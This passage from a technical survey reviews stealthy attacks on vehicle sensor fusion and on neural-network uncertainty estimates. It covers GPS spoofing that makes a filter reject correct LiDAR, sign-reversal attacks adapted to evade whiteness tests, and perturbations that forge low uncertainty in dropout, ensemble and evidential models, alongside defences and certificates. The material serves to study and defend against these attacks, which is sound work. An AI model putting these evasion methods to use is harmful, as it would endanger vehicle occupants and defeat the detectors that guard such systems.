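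But 14 per cent of the windows on the real recording ended with errors above 2 metres. In these, the error grew exponentially, much as it did when the experimenters removed the LiDAR altogether. The logs revealed that the gate had begun to reject the LiDAR. The estimate had moved so far towards the false GPS position that the correct LiDAR position now looked like the outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the *take-over effect*. (Learned systems can also suppress a clean stream, though by other means.)

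The uncertain filter in the earlier table shows how a take-over can begin. The largest GPS offset that passes the gate moves its estimate by 0.51 metres. Accepting that reading also lowers the filter's variance from 0.09 to 0.0225, so the filter becomes more certain of a worse estimate. If a LiDAR reading then arrives with the correct position and a reported variance of 0.04, its chi-squared value is 0.51² / (0.0225 + 0.04), or about 4.1, and the gate rejects it. In the confident filter, the GPS offset would have moved the estimate by only 0.10 metres. A correct LiDAR reading with a variance of 0.01 would then have a chi-squared value of about 0.5, pass the gate and remove over 40 per cent of that error. In Apollo, the process took several readings instead of one.

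Four factors could in theory have enabled a take-over: the filter's initial uncertainty, the LiDAR's reported uncertainty, a mismatch between the LiDAR and the estimate, and the IMU readings. The two measures of uncertainty had the strongest association with take-overs, with odds ratios of 21 and 12, compared with 6 for the mismatch and 2 for the IMU readings. Their correlations with take-overs were moderate, at 0.42 and 0.44, so high uncertainty makes a take-over much more likely but does not guarantee one.

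An attacker in the following car can't see the filter's uncertainty. In FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues built on these findings, the attacker infers it from how the victim drives. The attacker first holds the false GPS position at a constant distance from the true one and watches for unusual drift. A well-designed system rarely strays far from the centre of its lane, so such drift suggests that the filter is uncertain and is accepting the false readings. The attacker then increases the distance exponentially.

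The experiments used six recordings of real driving. One was the Apollo recording, and the other five came from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset, collected in South Korea, with three from local roads and two from highways. For each recording, there were settings that let an attack of up to two minutes push the estimate far enough to leave the road from at least 97 per cent of the possible starting points, and far enough to enter the wrong lane from at least 91.3 per cent. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. Both stages were necessary, since on the Apollo recording the full attack succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts to leave the road, compared with 14 per cent for the first stage alone and 10 per cent for the second. Random false positions succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent.

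Some of the test conditions made the attack harder. The KAIST data lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR software needs, so the experimenters supplied perfect LiDAR positions with a typical reported variance. They also chose the local recordings on which the filter's confidence was highest. The attack still worked, which suggests that a take-over does not require errors in the LiDAR positions themselves.

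The headline success rates also overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the experimenters tried many settings on each recording and chose the best ones for it. When they chose the settings on four KAIST recordings and tested them on the fifth, the success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 per cent. They estimated that an attacker could find such settings with about an hour of trials on cars of the same model.

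Replaying a recording also leaves out the car's reaction to the attack. When Shen and colleagues added Apollo's steering to the Apollo recording, the rates fell only slightly, to 97.0 and 93.9 per cent, and in a simulator running the complete system, the car hit a road barrier and a stop sign. They did not try the attack on a real car because of the cost and the laws on broadcasting false GPS signals. The evidence for other manufacturers is also limited. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two openly available filter designs, but these were so inaccurate that random false positions usually sent the car off the road too.

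### An attack learned from recordings

Classical stealthy attacks require a mathematical model of the target. In October 2026, Mairaj ud din and colleagues replaced that model with a neural network trained on recordings of normal operation. One part of their system predicts the attacked sensor's normal reading from its past values and the other sensors. A second part adds a deviation to that prediction. Its training rewards large deviations from the true reading and penalises any that would exceed the normal range of prediction error. A third part, a critic network, pushes the false data to resemble normal data from all the sensors taken together.

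They tested the result on a simulated 380 kg electric vehicle changing lanes at 20 km/h. The attacker altered only the sensor for lateral offset, the vehicle's sideways distance from its planned path. The vehicle strayed up to 2.51 metres and spent 3.37 seconds outside a corridor that allowed 0.9 metres on either side. The chi-squared alarm went off on 0.7 per cent of readings during the attack, compared with 0.9 per cent in normal driving. When the attack could not use the other sensors' data, the vehicle strayed at most 0.83 metres. A version without memory of past readings set off the alarm.

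The experiment fits the theory closely. The other two sensors measured heading and the rate of turning, neither of which changes if the vehicle is further to one side. The attacker therefore controlled the only direct measurement of lateral position, which is a mode with an eigenvalue of 1. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a car in which GPS, LiDAR and a camera all measure lateral position.

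The name "model-free" refers to what the attacker has to know, but the attack still requires considerable access. The attacker must be able to read, decode and overwrite messages on the vehicle's internal network, and the network must not authenticate them. Training requires long, clean recordings of normal operation, and conditions during the attack must match those in the recordings. FusionRipper needs no access to the internal network, only a radio transmitter and a car following close behind the target.

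In a second closed-loop test, the attack ran in real time on a laboratory rig that connected a simulated truck to a physical truck network. Under cruise control, the simulated truck's speed deviated from normal by up to 7.7 km/h, again without raising the alarm rate. The test showed that the attack can keep up with real network timing, but it did not demonstrate the attack on a truck on the road.

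Mairaj ud din and colleagues report that the lane attack evaded five published intrusion detectors. Two of them, which monitor only the attacked channel, flagged 0.1 per cent of the false readings. The other three, which compare several channels, flagged 23 to 28 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Most false readings still passed these three, but a monitor that counted alarms over a second or two would probably detect the increase from 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

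### Detectors that look for patterns over time

A chi-squared gate tests each innovation separately and ignores its sign. The simplest improvement is to average the signed innovations, which slows the attack considerably but does not stop it. In the earlier example, each innovation had a standard deviation of 20 cm and the attack shifted it by 4 cm. The average of 400 independent innovations has a standard deviation of 1 cm, so a steady 4 cm shift would be easy to detect. The attacker can respond by reducing the shift to 1 cm, which is hard to distinguish from noise in such an average. At an eigenvalue of 1, the error after 400 steps is then 1 metre instead of 4.

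An attacker can also corrupt the estimate without a steady shift. Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation*, consider a sensor that runs its own Kalman filter and sends the innovations over a network to a remote estimator. An attacker on the network reverses the sign of some of them. Each reversal moves the remote estimate the wrong way but leaves the innovation's size unchanged. Any detector that uses only the size, including the chi-squared test and versions that sum its results over time, therefore produces the same output as it would without the attack.

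Whiteness tests check whether each innovation is uncorrelated with those before it, as it should be in a correctly tuned filter. Reversing the signs of innovations creates correlation only with some kinds of noise. With normally distributed noise, positive and negative innovations are equally likely whatever their sizes, so the altered sequence has the same statistics as the original and no test of the received innovations can detect the attack. Real sensors often produce occasional large errors, which can link the signs of neighbouring innovations to their sizes. Reversing only the largest innovations does the most damage, but with such sensors it leaves a correlation.

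*When Stealth Requires Memory*, a second paper by Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), measures how often a whiteness test detects the simple attack. Over 5,000 readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the test detected it between 12.8 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on how many messages the attacker altered. The paper then adapts the attack to the test. The correlation between consecutive innovations comes only from neighbouring pairs in which the attacker reverses one and not the other, so the adapted attack reverses several in a row to leave fewer such pairs. It did 80 to 96 per cent as much damage as the simple attack and cut the detection rate by a factor of 2.3 to 71. In the best case for the attacker, detection fell from 100 per cent to 1.4 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate.

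A whiteness test takes little computation and needs no new hardware, so it is still worth including despite these results. But they show that catching a simple attack is little evidence that the test will catch an adaptive one. The results also apply only to a narrow setting in which the network carries innovations instead of raw readings, the estimate isn't used for control, and the system is stable, so the error remains bounded. They don't cover GPS spoofing by radio, because the spoofer has no innovations to reverse.

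An attack can pass one test and fail another, so a guarantee has to cover every test. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) define stealth independently of any particular detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. For weaker forms of stealth, a number ε limits how fast any detector's false-alarm probability can fall as data accumulates while its probability of catching the attack stays above a fixed minimum. They calculate the most damage an attacker can do at a given ε. Their results apply to false commands sent to a system's actuators, so the limits do not carry over directly to false sensor readings.

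### Trusted sensors and coded readings

A sensor that the attacker cannot alter limits which false shifts in the estimate can stay hidden. If Hₜ contains the rows of H for the trusted sensors, a perfectly hidden shift c in a static estimate must satisfy Hₜc = 0. The trusted sensors therefore have to measure the quantity being protected. A trusted compass would not reveal a false lateral offset in a single reading, although over time it might reveal the steering that the offset causes.

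Shen and colleagues suggest checking a car's estimated position against the lane markings that its camera detects. Both of their attack goals take the car out of its lane, and many cars already had lane detection in 2020. The check would have to allow for worn markings and intended lane changes, and an attacker can deceive a camera too. Even after detecting an attack, the car still lacks a reliable position and may stop on a highway because it cannot safely find the hard shoulder.

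Trust can also come from authentication, which lets a receiver verify who sent a message. For some detectors, authenticating the sensor data once in every fixed interval is enough to keep the error bounded under any stealthy attack. Authenticating civilian GPS signals, though, requires changes to satellites and receivers, and an attacker can still record and replay genuine signals.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure that needs fewer resources, for attacks on the network between the sensors and the filter. The sensors multiply their readings by a secret invertible matrix Σ before sending them, and the receiver multiplies by Σ⁻¹. Readings that haven't been tampered with come out unchanged. If an attacker adds a false signal a designed for the original system, the receiver's multiplication turns it into Σ⁻¹a. For a suitable Σ, this no longer fits the system's dynamics, and the innovations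 grow until the chi-squared test raises an alarm.

The method depends on keeping Σ secret. An attacker who observes enough traffic may be able to estimate Σ, so Miao and colleagues change it over time. The method also requires the readings to be genuine when the sensors encode them, so it does not help against GPS spoofing, where the receiver measures a false signal and would encode the false position like any other.

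### Active probing

A defender can also move the system slightly and check whether the sensors register the movement. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) tested this on a simulated drone whose GPS and LiDAR were both under attack. The attack changed the drone's path without setting off the chi-squared test. The defender then added small accelerations to the normal commands. It used the trusted sensors to compute the range of readings an uncompromised GPS or LiDAR could give, and treated any reading outside this range as false. It chose the accelerations to push that range away from the readings the attacker was likely to produce.

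Probing detected a weaker attack on the GPS after 1.7 seconds and on the LiDAR after 4.6 seconds. It detected a stronger attack after 0.7 seconds on the GPS and 1.4 seconds on the LiDAR, because larger falsifications are easier to distinguish from genuine readings.

Miao and colleagues proved that no signal added to the controls can make a stealthy sensor attack easier to detect, but their proof concerns a different attacker, one who adds a false amount to the real reading. If the probe moves the drone half a metre to the left, both the real reading and the filter's prediction shift by half a metre, so the difference between them stays the same. The attacker in the drone study instead simulates the drone's flight under the normal control law, without the probe, and reports the simulated positions. Probing can expose this attack because the reported position doesn't shift when the probe moves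 the drone.

The method also requires the ordinary detector to raise a suspicion first and the defender to know which sensors to trust. In the simulation, the trusted sensors were the IMU and the barometer, which provided velocity and height but no horizontal position. The defender had to calculate horizontal position from velocity, which becomes less certain over time. The probes were also fairly strong, with a limit of 2 metres per second squared along each axis, which a drone in open air can tolerate more easily than a car in a narrow lane. This limit was still below the 2.94 metres per second squared that would have guaranteed separation according to the advance calculation. An attacker who could read the actual commands, perhaps on the same network that carries the sensor data, could add the probe to their own simulation and report the movement the defender expects.

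## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up under attack

A neural network's uncertainty estimate, unlike a Kalman filter's gain, depends on the current image or scan, so an attacker who alters the input can affect both the prediction and its reported uncertainty. Most research tests this on a single network without fusion. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker tries to change the uncertainty or only the predicted class.

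### How a network estimates its uncertainty

The simplest uncertainty measures use the class probabilities a classifier already outputs. One is the probability of the top class, and another is the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if every class has an equal share (2.30 for ten classes). These measures suit *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a pen stroke that could be a 5 or an S. They are less suited to *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the input shows an object that never appeared in training.

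Monte Carlo dropout tries to capture both. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. The Monte Carlo version continues to do so afterwards, runs each input through the network T times and compares the outputs. If ŷₜ is the vector of class probabilities from run t, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ‖²,

which is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. With two classes, if half the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If every run gives (0.9, 0.1), U is 0, whether or not the answer is right.

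A deep ensemble applies similar statistics to several networks that engineers train separately, from different random starting weights.

Evidential networks need only one run. In the design that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. Then

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, u = K/S.

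The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives class k the probability αₖ/S, and u is the uncertainty. The table shows examples with ten classes.

| Evidence | S | Uncertainty u | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 40 for one class | 50 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 20 for each of two classes | 50 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
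| 90 for one class | 100 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The uncertainty u depends only on the total evidence, so contradictory evidence lowers it as much as consistent evidence does, and an attacker can lower it by adding evidence for any class. During training, a penalty pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, but it acts only on the training data. The estimate has weaknesses even without an attacker. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) trained an evidential network on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. Its uncertainty for ambiguous digits overlapped substantially with its uncertainty for pictures of clothing, which were not in its training data.

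Distance-based methods also need one run. The best known, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), learns a centre for each class in the network's feature space. It predicts the class with the closest centre and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty.

### The dropout detector and its evasion

Several researchers hoped that uncertainty would expose adversarial inputs. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that a perturbation pushes an image away from the region that real images occupy. Dropout runs should disagree there, because training has done little to constrain the network's output. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, also found higher uncertainty on adversarial images but warned that the problem needed much more research.

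Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout detector and nine others. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it caught 96 per cent of the adversarial images from two simple attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of normal images. They then tried a stronger attack, also not designed to evade the detector. The detector caught 75 per cent of those images on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

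Next, they designed an attack to evade the detector. Their first attempt included the uncertainty in the attack's objective, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images. That figure overstated the detector's robustness because the optimisation was flawed. No fixed setting balanced the uncertainty against the classification goal.

In the second attempt, Carlini and Wagner sampled several copies of the network, each with a different fixed dropout pattern. Without using the uncertainty formula, they searched for an image that every copy would put in the same wrong class. If enough copies agree, the detector's random runs will almost certainly agree too, so the variance will be close to zero. This attack evaded the detector 98 per cent of the time.

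Evading the dropout detector required larger perturbations. On MNIST, their average Euclidean length rose from 2.05 to 3.68, making them nearly visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, but the perturbations remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

### Why agreement can be forged

Agreement between networks is good evidence for a prediction only if the networks tend to make different mistakes. They often do on unfamiliar inputs, because chance differences in starting weights or dropout patterns have more effect where training data is scarce. If a random disturbance gives each of five networks an independent 30 per cent chance of choosing a particular wrong class, all five will choose it only about once in 400 cases.

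An attacker can search for an image that fools all five networks by adding up their losses and following the gradient of the sum. The networks have also learned the same task from the same data, so their errors aren't independent, and an adversarial image made for one network often fools another. When Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different parts of the MNIST data, 90 per cent of the adversarial images they made for one also worked on the other.

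### Dirichlet models under weak and strong attacks

Sensoy and colleagues tested their evidential network in 2018 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the classification error. The attack did not target the uncertainty. The evidential network reported very high uncertainty on its wrong predictions, while a dropout network was more accurate on the attacked digits but remained confident when it was wrong. This result may only seem to contradict the 2017 findings, because Sensoy and colleagues measured entropy, whereas the dropout detector used variance. They left deep ensembles out of the comparison because those had already been trained on adversarial examples.

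Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, examined four models that output Dirichlet distributions, including the evidential network by Sensoy and colleagues. They first used the iterative attack PGD to target only the predicted class, then measured how well uncertainty separated attacked images from the originals. Their metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 50 is chance and the minimum, about 31, means every attacked image looks more certain than every original. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network scored between 42 and 49 at all attack strengths. Another model, PostNet, scored 67 against small perturbations but 31 against the largest. Strong attacks on the class had made images look more certain than the originals, even though the attack was not designed to increase certainty.

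Some of the models detected FGSM better than PGD, which helps explain the encouraging result from 2018. FGSM's single step may move an image just past the boundary between two classes, where uncertainty is high, while PGD's repeated steps can move it well beyond that boundary.

Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty estimates directly, trying to make familiar images look unfamiliar or the reverse. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers. Without an attack, the evidential network scored 80.3 at separating the two sets. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 reduced the score to 21.7 when it altered the familiar images and to 34.6 when it altered the unfamiliar ones. The other three models did no better overall.

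In the same study, attacks of size 0.5 on the unfamiliar data reduced PostNet's score from 74.5 to 32.1 on a table of electric-motor measurements, but attacks of size 4 raised it to 99.4. The high score probably reflects a poor search by the attack rather than robustness, because an attacker with a limit of 4 could reuse the smaller perturbation.

### Wrong confidence with the right labels

An attack can corrupt a model's uncertainty estimates without changing any of its predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, raised the model's confidence in wrong predictions and lowered its confidence in correct ones. If a perturbation would have changed the predicted class, they shrank it until the class stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

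They measured the damage as the error rate among predictions above a confidence threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds. For EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier, this average rose from 6.9 to 55.3 per cent, although the attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.5 per cent of its range. The classifier's overall accuracy stayed at 77.67 per cent, but nearly all of the most confident fifth of its predictions were wrong.

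These figures assume full access to the network. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an attack without that access, computing the perturbations on ten substitute networks and using only the target's predicted labels. With a perturbation limit ten times larger, the average error rate still reached 30.1 per cent. In both settings, the attacker must also know which predictions are wrong or have another model that can estimate this. That would often be hard for someone tampering with a live sensor, but an attacker who only wants to raise confidence everywhere does not need this information.

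Ensembles resisted the attack better than a single network. The table gives the average error rate, in per cent, for ResNet50 classifiers when the attacker has full access.

| Model | No attack | Pixel limit 0.05% | Pixel limit 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 53.3 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4 | 15.5 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 51.1 |

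With the smaller limit, ten networks halve the damage. With the larger one, they make little difference.

Dropout gave almost no protection against an attacker with full access. With larger perturbations, attacking the ordinary class probability with dropout switched off did more damage than attacking the entropy of the dropout runs. This matches Carlini and Wagner's earlier finding that targeting the uncertainty formula isn't the best approach. Attacking the class probability also did more damage to SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that determines whether to accept each prediction. In one version, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.67 to 7.72 per cent when the attack targeted that output, and to 8.29 per cent when it targeted the class probability.

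### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, dropped the requirement to know the labels. Their attacker pushes uncertainty in one direction on every input, whether or not the prediction is correct. If δ is the perturbation and ε its size limit, the attacker solves

minimise γ · U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

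Setting γ = 1 gives an *overconfidence attack*, which lowers the reported uncertainty so that a user or a later component accepts unreliable predictions. Setting γ = −1 gives an *underconfidence attack*, which raises the uncertainty until the predictions seem useless. Ledda and colleagues defined both but tested only overconfidence attacks.

They compared two such attacks on dropout networks and ensembles. The minimum-variance attack directly reduces the variance of the sampled predictions. The stabilising attack raises the average probability p̄ of the class that is already most likely, by minimising −log p̄.

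The stabilising attack was more effective, probably because pushing the average probability of a class towards 1 lowers both variance and entropy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the average can approach 1 only if nearly every sampled prediction does. With an average of 0.99, the variance of that probability is at most 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the entropy is also low. The minimum-variance attack does not force entropy down in this way. It would succeed completely if every network gave two classes a probability of 0.5 each, because the variance would be zero even though the prediction was as ambiguous as possible.

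The main experiments used ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10. The dropout networks had dropout after every layer, at rates between 0.1 and 0.5, and each ensemble had five members. The largest perturbation allowed was 8/255, about 3 per cent of the pixel range. Neither attack reduced accuracy. An ensemble and a dropout network started with similar variances, but the attacks cut the ensemble's to around 10⁻⁶ and the dropout network's only to around 10⁻⁴.

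To test unfamiliar inputs, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. They attacked the unfamiliar images and then rejected the most uncertain predictions first, which should remove the unfamiliar images. As the perturbations grew, this began to remove familiar images instead. Overall, ensembles were the least robust method, and dropout tended to be the most robust.

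The difference may come from what the attacker can know in advance. An ensemble uses the same five networks every time, so an attacker with full access can optimise against the exact networks that will process the image. Dropout draws new random patterns at each run, so the attack has to work on patterns the attacker never sampled. Carlini and Wagner gave a similar explanation for the large perturbations they needed.

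Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles helped and dropout did not, but they compared ensembles with a single network, not with dropout. Their attack computed the gradient once, whereas Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps. Galil and El-Yaniv's dropout networks were also standard designs that apply dropout only near the output, so most of the computation was the same in every run. Both studies are consistent with ensembles being better than one network, and with dropout throughout a network being harder to fool than an ensemble of five. Ledda and colleagues expect larger ensembles to do better, but with more computation.

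DUQ was easier to attack than the sampling methods when the attacker also wanted a wrong prediction. Such an attack on dropout or an ensemble first raises the uncertainty, as the image crosses the boundary between classes, and only later lowers it. In DUQ, moving the image's features towards the centre of a wrong class changes the prediction and reduces the uncertainty at the same time. On unfamiliar images, small perturbations quickly degraded DUQ's estimates, but larger ones did not destroy them completely. Ledda and colleagues suggest that such images start too far from any centre for the attack to bring them very close.

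Their last experiment used semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, and the minimum-variance attack had trouble lowering it there. A more effective attack pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background. This removed the objects from the output, along with the edges where uncertainty had been high. A driving system would then receive an empty scene with low uncertainty.

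### Adversarially trained networks

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images that an attack perturbs during training. It is designed to prevent wrong predictions, but *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues that it also protects uncertainty estimates.

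Their theory covers a problem with two classes. Let z be the true probability of the first class for some ambiguous input. Ordinary training, with unlimited data, leads the network to predict z. If an attacker can shift the predicted probability by β, the best prediction under adversarial training becomes

α = z − β(2z − 1),

which is closer to one half. For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1 it is 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. Adversarially trained networks should therefore be underconfident.

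The argument is convincing for underconfidence attacks. With two classes, entropy is highest at the boundary between them, and adversarial training makes it harder to move an image to that boundary. For overconfidence attacks, the claim is only that entropy starts higher and so has further to fall before it reaches a dangerous level, which doesn't show that the attack lowers it less.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. For each of 8,000 images per dataset, they used PGD to find the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could produce. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the two ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 for all but one model, or 15 to 40 per cent of the full entropy scale. The remaining model had a gap of only 0.15, but the researchers marked this figure as unreliable because that model's architecture interferes with gradient-based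 attacks. On ImageNet, the average gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, or 20 to 33 per cent of the scale.

Most of the models were underconfident before the attack, as the theory predicts. After an overconfidence attack, five of the CIFAR-10 models and four of the ImageNet models were overconfident on average. Recognition of unfamiliar classes was measured by the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. Attacks on the unfamiliar images lowered this probability from about 0.82 to 0.65 for several models, but from 0.84 to 0.35 for one.

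Adversarial training appears to limit the damage and is the best-supported defence of uncertainty estimates on a single model, but an attacker can still distort them considerably. The study measured only entropy, and it ranked the trained models against each other without measuring the same gap for undefended ones. Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier seen no significant benefit in the one adversarially trained network they tested, although their figures are a little more favourable. At the middle perturbation size, the average error rate was 14.5 per cent with adversarial training and 29.2 per cent without it, but the difference disappeared at the largest size.

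*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests an adversarially trained model against an attack that targets entropy. The model performed poorly, although it was robust to standard attacks. Kopetzki and colleagues had earlier found that training Dirichlet models against attacks on the predicted class made their predictions more robust but did not improve their ability to detect attacks.

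### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests still give conflicting results on how uncertainty changes under attacks that don't target it. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports the same pattern as early work. FGSM and PGD caused a dropout network to misclassify images, and its uncertainty rose sharply. Neither attack tried to keep uncertainty low, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that do.

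*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found the opposite in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Three strong attacks, which again targeted the predicted class and not uncertainty, changed each pixel by at most 1/255 and lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets. Such attacks can produce false confidence as a by-product because, once an image is misclassified, further increasing the classification error also raises the probability of wrong classes, often of one in particular.

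Whether an evidential network's uncertainty rises under attack depends on how the network was trained. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) applied FGSM, the kind of attack Sensoy and colleagues had used, to an evidential network trained on CIFAR-100. The network's uncertainty stayed low as the attack grew stronger, unless training included a sufficiently strong penalty on evidence for incorrect classes.

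*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that, under attacks aimed at the predicted class, a classifier trained by reinforcement learning kept a higher entropy than ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers did. The paper attributes this to the classifier's gradients, which are small and change direction, slowing the attack. An attack that doesn't rely on those gradients might get further, as with the CIFAR-10 model whose score Ledda and colleagues called unreliable.

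Attacks aimed at uncertainty itself have had more consistent results. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested them on a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights. The attacks raised the network's uncertainty, measured as entropy, on handwritten digits, the kind of image it was trained on, and lowered it on unfamiliar images of letters. Raising the entropy on digits alone made the network nearly useless for telling digits from letters. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, changing the graph to alter a prediction's confidence while preserving its label.

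*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses attacks on confidence to train evidential networks. Each training step searches for the perturbation that most distorts the Dirichlet parameters, then updates the network to reduce the distortion. This addresses a gap that Galil and El-Yaniv had pointed out in ordinary adversarial training, which concentrates on images that cross the boundary between classes, although an attack on confidence can work without crossing it.

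A model's owner can also create false uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows how to train a network to output low confidence in chosen regions of the input space while still predicting the right labels. This requires control of the model rather than its input.

### What certified bounds guarantee

Every result so far comes from specific attacks, and a stronger attack could do more damage. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change some property of the output.

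Kopetzki and colleagues obtained certificates by randomised smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes the majority decision. Here the decision was whether the uncertainty lay below a threshold, which marked the image as familiar, or above it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of all noisy copies would give the majority decision, then no perturbation shorter than

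R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change that decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.23. The method estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

A certified decision is stable but may still be wrong. The table shows results for models with ordinary training. The familiar images come from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones show house numbers. Each number is the percentage of images with a certified decision of that kind.

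| Model and noise level | Familiar images certified as familiar | Familiar images certified as unfamiliar | Unfamiliar images certified as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network, σ = 0.1 | 53.2 | 43.0 | 54.9 |
| Evidential network, σ = 0.5 | 13.1 | 82.8 | 94.3 |
| PostNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PriorNet, σ = 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models in the last two rows gave every image the same answer, so the answer carried no information, even though no attack within the certified size could change it. Adversarial training did not solve the problem, because it generally improved the certificates for either familiar or unfamiliar images and worsened them for the other group.

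The certified perturbations are also small. For the evidential network at σ = 0.1, the average radius for correctly certified familiar images was 0.15. Ledda and colleagues let each value in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 8/255, and changing every value by that much gives a perturbation of length 1.74. A sticker on a road sign or a fully falsified sensor reading could produce a far larger perturbation.

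Other certificates limit the confidence value itself. Kopetzki and colleagues cite a method by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) that calculates, layer by layer, the range of values a network could produce for any image within a set distance of an unfamiliar one. This gives an upper limit on the probability of the top class under any attack within that distance. For a fusion system that uses this probability as its confidence, the limit is more useful than a certified yes-or-no decision because it also restricts how much weight a false input could gain. It covers only softmax probabilities, so a designer who weights streams by dropout variance or evidential uncertainty would need a separate proof.

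## Making a corrupted sensor look reliable

False certainty in a single network misleads whatever relies on its output. In a fusion system, it also reduces the influence of the sensors that still work. Much of the evidence on this comes from TMC, a design from *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Researchers in this field call each stream a view, although the views in their test data are often sets of features computed from the same picture.

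TMC runs a separate evidential network on each view and computes the total S and the uncertainty u = K/S as in the previous section. It also gives each class k a *belief* bₖ = eₖ/S, where eₖ is the evidence for that class, so the beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1.

### Confidence as a by-product

As the previous section noted, an attack that aims only for a wrong answer can also produce false confidence. The main part of TMC's training loss shows how this happens in an evidential network. For a correct class y, it is

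L = ψ(S) − ψ(e_y + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. The loss is small when the correct class has nearly all the evidence. Suppose there are two classes, A is correct, and an attacker uses PGD to increase this loss.

| Stage of the attack | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Loss | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Evidence for A removed | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
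| Evidence for B added | 0 | 98 | 5.18 | 0.02 |

Removing the evidence for A makes the network uncertain. After that, the attack can increase the loss only by adding evidence for B, which makes the network more certain than it was on the clean input.

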